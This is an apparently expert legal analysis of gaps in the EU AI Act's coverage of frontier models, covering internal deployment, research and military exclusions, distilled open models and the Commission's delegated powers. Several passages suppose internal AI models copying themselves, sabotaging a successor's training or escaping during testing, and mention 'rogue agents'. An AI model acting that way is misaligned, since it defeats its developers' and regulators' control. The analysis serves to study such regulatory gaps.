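The AI Office can test a model, require its developer to reduce a risk or have the model withdrawn, but only if the Act covers that model. Coverage depends on Articles 2 and 3, which set the Act's scope and definitions, and no delegated act can extend them. Parliament and the Council amended both articles in July 2026, but the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no change to the exclusions for research and military uses.

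### What counts as placing a model on the market

Article 2(1)(a) applies to companies that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service in the EU. For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing on the market. The European Commission's page of definitions shows that this omission is important.

| Term | Meaning | Covers |
|---|---|---|
| Placing on the market | Making something available on the EU market for the first time | Systems and models |
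| Making available on the market | Supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free | Systems and models |
| Putting into service | Supplying it to a deployer for first use, or for the company's own use in the EU | Systems only |

The Act covers a hiring tool that a company builds for its own office in Madrid, even if the company never sells it, because the company is putting a system into service. Article 2 has no equivalent rule for a model that a company builds for its own use.

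Article 3(63)'s definition of a general-purpose model also excludes any model that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing it on the market. Such a model cannot be classed as a systemic-risk model, however capable it is, because only general-purpose models can be.

### Models on their way to release

The European Commission nonetheless expects providers to assess and mitigate systemic risk from the start of the large pre-training run, with more thorough checks before key decisions. This is hard to reconcile with Article 3(63), or with the exemption for pre-release research in Article 2(8). One way to resolve this is to read the duties as arising at release but also covering the model's earlier development. On this reading, the Commission could ask on release day for the risk assessment that the company should have made during training, and fine the company if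 there was none. It could not intervene during training, and if the company cancelled the release, the duties would never arise.

The guidelines narrow the gap by counting everything a provider develops from one pre-training run as the same model. If a company sells one version and keeps a stronger one from the same run for its staff, the stronger version is part of a model already on the market. Only a model from a new pre-training run falls outside this rule.

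The Article 2(8) exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a developer that deliberately ran an unreleased agent on the live internet could lose it. An accidental escape fits the Act's definition of such testing less well, because the definition describes something a company does to gather data on how a system performs its intended purpose. Losing the exemption would not by itself mean the model had been placed on the market.

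### Models that never leave the company

AI researchers commonly assume that the most capable models at any given time are ones that developers use internally, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*. Developers release some of these models later and may never release others. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in early 2026 that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average. Developers also use such models to help build new ones, as Anthropic does with Claude.

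If the Act covers only released models, a company that decides a model is too dangerous to sell but keeps using it internally has fewer duties than a company that sells a safer one. An internal model can still copy itself, attack other companies' systems or sabotage the training of its successor, and it may have fewer safeguards than a public version.

Pistillo gives the fullest legal analysis of the problem and calls it an open question. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, but the EU Act contains no such express requirement.

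The best argument for covering such models rests on recital 97, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces. It runs in four steps:

1. A company builds its own model into its own system, such as a coding agent.
2. It puts that system into service for its own use in the EU, for example by giving engineers in Dublin access.
3. Under the recital, the company has then placed the model on the market as well.
4. The recital exempts models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

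The first step is easy to satisfy. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), Sun, Parker and colleagues reviewed how 896 academic papers and more than 80 official documents define these terms. They propose that a model is the trained parameters and architecture, while a system adds other components, including an interface. The European Commission likewise says that an AI agent will typically be a system, because it usually has some form of interface. A developer can hardly use a model to do research if it has no tools and no way to receive instructions.

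The European Commission has also accepted the fourth step. In questions and answers from December 2024, it wrote that the exemption for internal processes applies only if the model does not pose systemic risk.

The third step is the weakest, because a recital cannot create a duty and Article 2(1)(a) leaves out putting models into service. Pistillo rejects a generous reading of another recital, on scientific research, because it would depart from the articles. A company could raise the same objection to recital 97. The Commission would answer that the recital only explains what "placing on the market" means, but it would still have to stretch the word "supply" to cover a company that supplies only itself.

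The word "always" in the fourth step has a similar problem. It covers only general-purpose models with systemic risk, and Article 3(63) excludes models that a company uses only for research before release from the definition of a general-purpose model. The Commission would reply that this exclusion ends once the company places the model on the market, so the dispute again depends on the third step.

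Pistillo's second proposal is to read "placing on the market" as including use in the developer's own business. An EU regulation on goods linked to deforestation defines commercial activity in roughly this way. But Pistillo concedes that this reading would leave little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service. Courts are reluctant to make a legal term redundant.

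His third argument is that leaving out internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them makes little sense for a law concerned with risk, because the Act would still cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models. This is a fair criticism of the text, but a court may decide that only Parliament and the Council can fix it. Adding "or putting into service" to the wording on models in Article 2(1)(a) would fix most of the problem.

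*All Governances Papers*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, summarises much the same case and also finds the legal position of internal general-purpose models uncertain. No court has ruled on it. The Commission has a respectable argument if people in the EU use the model, and a much weaker one if they do not.

### Research tools, specialised models and developers abroad

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a developer builds and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A company that automates AI research might try to rely on this exemption. Recital 25, however, distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, which is exempt only until the resulting system or model goes into use.

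The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's law on chemicals. REACH treats research as scientific if it is done under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year, and as product-oriented if it aims to develop a product or improve production. By analogy, deliberately training a small deceptive model to study deception would be scientific, while using a company's chips more efficiently would be product-oriented. A frontier model's work on designing its commercial successor is clearly product-oriented.

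The analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is an enormous project and is still scientific research, and the EU's data protection law counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. A company could also build a research-only agent around a general model and argue that the agent is exempt. If that argument succeeded, the first two steps of the recital 97 argument would no longer lead to the third, because the system itself would be outside the Act.

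Some specialised models may also fall outside the definition of a general-purpose model, including the protein model ESM3 and a model that only finds and exploits software flaws. The Commission counts code as text, so the model for software flaws would meet the usual criterion for a general-purpose model if it were trained with enough computation. But the guidelines make an exception for any model that can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech. The more narrowly a company trains a model for one dangerous task, the stronger its case that this exception applies and that it has no duties under the rules for general-purpose models.

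Developers can also avoid the Act's duties by staying out of the EU market. If a foreign company clearly and unequivocally rules out distribution and use of its model there, the Commission does not regard it as the provider. The duties then fall on anyone who builds the model into a system and brings that system to the EU. If nobody does so, the duties apply to no one, yet a pathogen or a botnet made with the model could still reach Europe. The threat of losing the EU market would not deter a company that never entered it.

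### No licence and no power to halt training

A developer that plans a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission, sometimes before training begins, but it can start training the same day and release the model without waiting for an answer. No provision lets the Commission refuse a training run, limit its size or order a general pause.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve models more slowly, and promised outside evaluators desks and access inside his company. Constantin (2026) replied in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of what he described had been EU law since August 2025. That is true of testing models, securing them and reporting incidents, but not of Amodei's main point, because Article 55 does not limit how fast capabilities may grow.

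The European Commission's *Article 93* page sets out the nearest substitute for a licence, which is the power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

| | Advance licence | Market restriction under Article 93 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to make the case | The developer, that the model is safe enough | The Commission, that the measure is necessary and appropriate |
| If nobody acts | The model stays off the market | The model stays on the market |
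| Models covered | Every model in the class | One model at a time |

Withdrawing a model quickly can be fairly close in effect to refusing it a licence if the model runs on the developer's own servers, since the company can switch off access within hours. Withdrawal comes far too late if anyone can download the model, because the developer can't switch off copies that people already have.

The Commission might try to use its Article 93 power before release. The article covers restricting the "making available" of a model and does not expressly require the model to be on sale already. The developer would argue that it is not yet a provider, because Article 3(3) defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. But Article 52 also uses "provider" for companies that must give notice before training ends, so this objection is not decisive. The bigger difficulty would be evidence,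 because the Commission could hardly gather any on an unreleased model unless the company cooperated.

The power must also serve a purpose the Act recognises. The recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* describes market restriction as one way to enforce compliance with the Act's obligations. A company that had met every obligation would have a good argument against a market restriction imposed just because the Commission thought AI was advancing too quickly.

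Article 93 falls further short of a training pause. "Withdrawal" and "recall" concern supply to others, and the Act defines both only for AI systems, not models. Neither would obviously stop a company from using or retraining a model in-house. If an evaluation of a released model raised serious concern, the Commission could require mitigation, and it could argue that this includes barring the company from using the model to train its successor. Recital 110 lists models training other models among the possible risks. But the Commission could not stop the company from starting a new pre-training run with human researchers, because that run would produce a different model, not yet placed on the market.

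A company could offer to pause, and the Commission could make the offer binding if the pause addressed a systemic risk. Signatories of the Code of Practice have also promised not to develop or use a model further while its risk is unacceptable, and the Code's definition of use includes a signatory's own use. But each company judges for itself what risk is acceptable. The Commission can fine a company for breaching Article 55 but not for breaching the Code, so it can enforce the promise for a purely internal model only if Article 55 covers that model.

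### A company that automates its own AI research

Suppose an American company trains a new model from scratch with 10^27 operations, a hundred times the compute threshold, and never releases it. Thousands of copies design experiments, write code and train the next model. Everyone who works with them is in California.

A catastrophic risk from a model that nobody has placed on the EU market lies beyond these powers, because the model falls outside the Act's scope under Article 2(1)(a). Annex III has no heading for this risk, and the compute threshold applies only to general-purpose models within the Act's scope.

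If the company sends the model's research results to staff in Dublin, Article 2(1)(c) may apply, because it covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU. That would bring the research system under the Act, but probably not the model inside it. For the model to be covered, recital 97 requires the company to put the system into service, and putting a system into service for its own use means using it in the EU. If the research system is not high-risk, the Act gives the company almost no duties for it.

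The Commission could also argue that a company places a model on the EU market by using it internally to train the next commercial model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model is placed on the market when a company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, and the company will presumably sell the next model in Europe. A court would probably reject this argument, because by the same logic a machine in an American factory would be on the EU market if the factory exported to France.

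Once the successor goes on sale in the EU, the Commission can ask how the company built it. Under the Code, the company's Model Report must also describe any use of AI to develop the successor further. Neither the Commission's request nor the report would prevent a loss of control that happened before the sale.

### A military system

If a European contractor built an agent that plans and carries out cyberattacks and sold it only to defence ministries and intelligence services, the Act would not apply. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. If the contractor also sold the agent to banks for testing their defences, it would no longer be sold exclusively for those purposes, and the Act would apply to the sales to banks.

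If the contractor built the agent on a commercial model, the model's developer would still have its duties under Article 55, including assessing cyber risks. The AI Office could evaluate the model but not the agent.

The military exclusion mentions only "AI systems", whereas the research exclusions mention both systems and models. Read literally, the model duties would still apply to a contractor that trained its own general-purpose model for the army, even if only soldiers used it. The Commission would be unlikely to succeed in enforcing these duties, because Article 2(3) also protects the member states' powers over national security, and demanding an army's test results would plainly interfere with those powers.

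The military exclusion is also the hardest to change. Parliament and the Council could rewrite the other definitions and exclusions by ordinary legislation, but Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to each member state. Removing the military exclusion entirely would probably require a treaty change.

### A small open model distilled from a large one

Finally, suppose a start-up uses a 400-billion-parameter model to write a trillion tokens of text, much of it on virology. It then trains a 20-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, including these, and publishes the smaller model for anyone to download.

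Training the small model takes 6 × (2×10^10) × 10^13 = 1.2×10^24 operations, and generating the text takes another 8×10^23. The total is 2×10^24, a fifth of the threshold. Including the large model's training, at 3.6×10^25 operations, would put the total well above the threshold, but under the Commission's guidelines developers need not count the training of a parent model used in distillation. If the generated text was already public, they need not count the 8×10^23 either.

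The Commission could designate the small model even though it falls below the compute threshold, but Article 3(64) requires high-impact capabilities to match those of the most advanced models. The small model may match its teacher in virology but be far behind it in everything else. In that case, the Commission has no basis for designating it unless equivalence in one dangerous field is enough or the model has a very wide reach.

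The outcome might differ if the developer of the large model had done the distilling. The guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart, so the Commission could argue that the small model is part of the large one and shares its status. A start-up that obtained the text through a paid service has no such connection to the original training run.

Under a free and open-source licence, the start-up would be exempt from two of the four ordinary duties in Article 53(1), which are to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office and information for companies that build on the model. For a model that might help someone make a pathogen, the start-up's remaining duties under that article would be to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

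## How have the powers been used so far, and who wants them used differently?

Parliament and the Council would have to legislate to close most of these gaps. The Commission does not seem to have used any of its existing delegated powers. By early December 2026, 28 months after the Act entered into force, there was no public sign of an adopted or draft delegated act under it. The implementation timeline that the European Parliament's research service updated on 21 October lists none. The timeline may be incomplete, but an adopted act would be hard to miss because the Commission would have had to send it to Parliament and the Council for possible objections. A draft shown only to national experts would be easier to miss.

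### The Commission's priorities for 2026

The Commission has done most of its work under the Act through guidelines, the Code of Practice and implementing acts. One implementing act set up the scientific panel. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* describes the draft of another, which sets out how the Commission will evaluate models and fine their providers but adds no new duties.

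In February 2026 the Commission drew up an internal list of the secondary legislation it wanted to prepare first. Bertuzzi, of the news service MLex, reported on the list from a document MLex had seen, and LexisNexis summarised his report two days later.

| Work | Status in February 2026 | Delegated power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure for enforcing the model rules | Priority, first on the list | None |
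| Regulatory sandboxes | Priority | None |
| The AI Office's supervision of AI systems | Priority | None |
| Review of the compute threshold | Priority | Article 51(3), if the review leads to a change |
| Criteria for designating systemic-risk models | Put off | Article 52(4) |
| Method for estimating energy consumption | Put off | Article 53(5) |
| Codes of practice | Put off | None |

It was unclear whether the items in the last three rows would appear later in 2026 or not at all that year. The item on codes probably referred to the implementing acts that approve them. In July the Omnibus abolished the power to adopt those acts.

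Delaying the designation criteria does little immediate harm, because the Commission can already designate models under Annex XIII. The delay to the energy method may matter more than it seems, because the same power covers methods for measuring training computation.

Ten months after drawing up the list, the Commission had published no proposal from its review of the threshold. The question has been open for almost two years, since France raised it in January 2025. Those pressing hardest for a change want a higher threshold, so a delegated act could well free models from Article 55 rather than bring more under it.

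### Delegated acts with a deadline

None of the delegated acts that the Commission must adopt by a fixed date covers frontier models. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council created three new delegated powers, two in the AI Act and one in the Machinery Regulation. All three concern the rules for high-risk systems, and the Commission must use two of them.

Under Article 2(13), the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify when manufacturers of regulated products can skip requirements in Articles 9 to 15 or obligations in Articles 17 to 25 because a product law already gives at least equal protection. For example, a company that makes AI-based medical devices might no longer have to satisfy the AI Act's rules on quality management if medical device law already covers them. The exemptions must not reduce the Act's overall level of protection. But the Commission decides what counts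 as equal protection, and a court would probably overturn its judgement only if it were plainly wrong.

The other obligation arises because Parliament and the Council loosened the rules for machinery by taking it out of the part of the Act where the high-risk requirements apply directly. To restore the protection, the Commission must now write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament or the Council can take up to four months to object, so the Commission should adopt these acts by about the end of March 2028.

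Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that this leaves workers' protections unsettled. The two trade union officials imagine a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a person, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee. They are right about that, but the problem is less serious than it sounds because the high-risk rules for other regulated products also start only on 2 August 2028. Machinery workers will fall behind only if the Commission is late or leaves something out.

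The two deadlines also give the Commission a legal reason to work on product rules before retargeting the Act. If it misses either one, a government could sue it for failing to act, but suing over the compute threshold would be much harder.

### Are delegated acts really the fast route?

The Omnibus weakens the argument for using delegated acts on the grounds that legislation is slow, because it became law less than eight months after it was proposed. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and Parliament voted for the agreed text on 16 June. National governments then only had to approve Parliament's wording, according to the Council of the EU (2026). The Omnibus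 became law on 8 July and entered into force on 27 July.

| Measure | Starting point | Entry into force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | 1 August 2024 | 39 months |
| AI Omnibus | Proposal, 19 November 2025 | 27 July 2026 | 8 months |
| Nuclear and gas delegated act | Draft to national experts, 31 December 2021 | 4 August 2022 | 7 months |

The most controversial delegated act of recent years was therefore only about five weeks faster than the Omnibus. A delegated act under the AI Act with the same ten weeks of preparation would take about six months. If Parliament or the Council extended the objection period, it would take about nine months, longer than the Omnibus did.

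The Omnibus was unusually quick, though, and a law on frontier models would probably take longer. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, so anyone who wanted a delay had to get it adopted before then. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries question proposed approach for delaying AI Act’s key duties*, reported that some governments were already asking in December what would happen if the amendments missed that date. There was also little dispute that a delay was needed. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a position paper from the digital industry's European trade association, describes the need as widely acknowledged. A proposal to tighten the rules for OpenAI or Google would have no such deadline and would face much more opposition.

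The Commission's reluctance to begin has delayed action on the compute threshold, and no procedure can fix that. A six-month route helps little if the Commission spends two years deciding whether to use it.

Legislation can also make changes that delegated acts cannot, such as the Omnibus's ban on AI systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Köver (2026) reported in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, on the day of the deal, that negotiators had added the ban. It began to apply less than seven months later.

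But once the Commission proposes an amendment, it loses control of what else changes. The title of its Omnibus proposal listed two regulations to amend, the AI Act and a civil aviation law, and the final title added the Machinery Regulation. A proposal to strengthen Article 55 could likewise come back with a higher compute threshold or a narrower definition of systemic risk. Parliament and the Council can only accept or block a delegated act. For people who want stricter frontier rules, this protection is a better reason to prefer delegated acts than their speed.

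### Who wants the Act retargeted, and who objects?

Most campaigners for stricter treatment of frontier models are not asking for delegated acts. In their open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain ask for checks on providers' claims and enforcement of the existing rules. According to Uuk, they also want the EU to support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed. A delegated act could help with the checks, since training computation would be easier to check with the common method that the Commission put off in February.

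Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, has also complained mainly about enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an interview in which he said that enforcement was not at the level he would like and that the Commission's working methods do not suit such a fast-changing field. Kristo Lehtonen of Sitra, Finland's public innovation fund, wants the Act updated as well as enforced.

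The argument for updating the law's coverage is that the danger has grown since Parliament and the Council wrote the rules, as this summer's break-ins showed.

The best reply is that OpenAI and Anthropic already had duties under Article 55 when those break-ins happened, so a lower threshold or an extra designation criterion would have made no difference to either company. This is a good reason to put enforcement first, but the next developer's small distilled model may be just as good at hacking and still fall below the threshold.

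Industry and several governments want the Commission to use its powers to lighten the regulatory burden. DIGITALEUROPE argued in February that companies could not realistically comply in time, and supported the delay as a pause before deeper simplification. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they only give Brussels more time.

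Nearly all of this concerns the older half of the Act, whose rules apply to far more businesses than the systemic-risk duties. Someone could agree with everything Raposo says about high-risk systems and still want tougher rules for frontier models. The Commission would not contradict itself by removing duplicate paperwork for medical devices and adding capability tests for the most advanced models.

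The industry's argument about predictability does carry over. A company commits money and chips to a training run months in advance, and it cannot plan well if the threshold moves every year. Bertuzzi made a similar point in April when he called the threshold an early test of how the Act's adaptability fits with legal predictability. The Commission could address much of this concern by announcing changes well ahead and preserving the status of models it already knows about. An outdated threshold is not very predictable either if companies expect the Commission to change it but don't know when or in which direction.

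People who worry about present harms have reason to think their concerns already get lower priority. Parliament and the Council postponed the rules for hiring tools, credit scoring and the other uses in Annex III by 16 months, while enforcement of the rules for AI models began on schedule. The Code of Practice also treats discrimination as secondary. Ståhl and Romani do not discuss frontier models, but their forklift is a fair example of what could wait longer if the Commission's few specialists worked on pathogens and self-copying models.

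One reply is that other EU laws already deal with many present harms. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Lena-Maria Böswald, of the think tank interface, considers that law the primary framework for the risks that ChatGPT's design and use create for fundamental rights, elections and minors. The Digital Services Act does not regulate how companies build or train models, so the AI Act has to cover that. This supports assigning frontier risks to the AI Office's model specialists.

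The reply works for chatbots but not for most of Annex III. The Digital Services Act does little for someone whose job application or benefit claim an algorithm has rejected. Data protection and equality law apply, but do not require the provider to test the software before selling it. Böswald also insists that neither law can replace the other. It is therefore easy to defend using the AI Office's new powers against frontier developers, but harder to defend removing uses from Annex III to make room for that work.

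The Commission is still working on present harms in any case. It is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a template that certain users of high-risk systems must use to assess how those systems affect people's fundamental rights. The Act's Advisory Forum, a body of companies and civil society groups that advises the Commission, met on 16 November and discussed whether to work on AI companions or on AI agents.

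Another objection is that the Commission should not make this choice at all. Austria has argued in its nuclear appeal that a delegated act settled questions that belong to the legislature. Several governments raised related concerns during the Omnibus negotiations. The Commission's proposal, published by the Council of the EU, would have linked the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other tools. Bertuzzi reported that governments, including some that supported a delay, wanted clearer criteria, more predictability and more involvement of national authorities. The final law sets fixed dates instead.

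The Omnibus strengthens this objection. If Parliament and the Council can amend the Act in eight months when they care enough, the Commission cannot easily argue that it must stretch its own powers because the legislature is too slow.

But the objection is weak against an ordinary use of the powers. Parliament and the Council themselves gave the Commission power over the threshold, and they left that power untouched in the Omnibus. If the Commission does nothing, the Act's coverage still changes as models improve, and Parliament and the Council get no chance to object.

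### Is there a plan to reopen the Act for frontier AI?

No such plan was public by early December 2026. Von der Leyen came closest on 16 September, when she called for pacing the development of frontier models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). A day later, Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) raised doubts about whether the EU could follow through. The Act does not let the Commission slow development across the industry, so making her idea binding would require a new law.

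She has not proposed one. According to Uuk's summary of a New York Times article from late September, von der Leyen and her commissioners had yet to decide whether to step up regulation. They feared economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not follow. Some members of the European Parliament have proposed adding liability rules for harm caused by AI, but those would mainly determine who pays after an accident.

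Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). She held a special meeting with the scientific panel the same day. The panel's members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, the European Commission reports.

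The Commission is pushing harder for rules outside the EU. Virkkunen has raised the subject at the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The EU also supports an initiative by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. After the US midterm elections in November, von der Leyen said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global governance, though it would take time.

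Virkkunen's confidence in the existing rules depends partly on whether the Act covers escapes during testing, which is still disputed. If the EU courts decided that it does not, she would find it hard to maintain that the rules are adequate.
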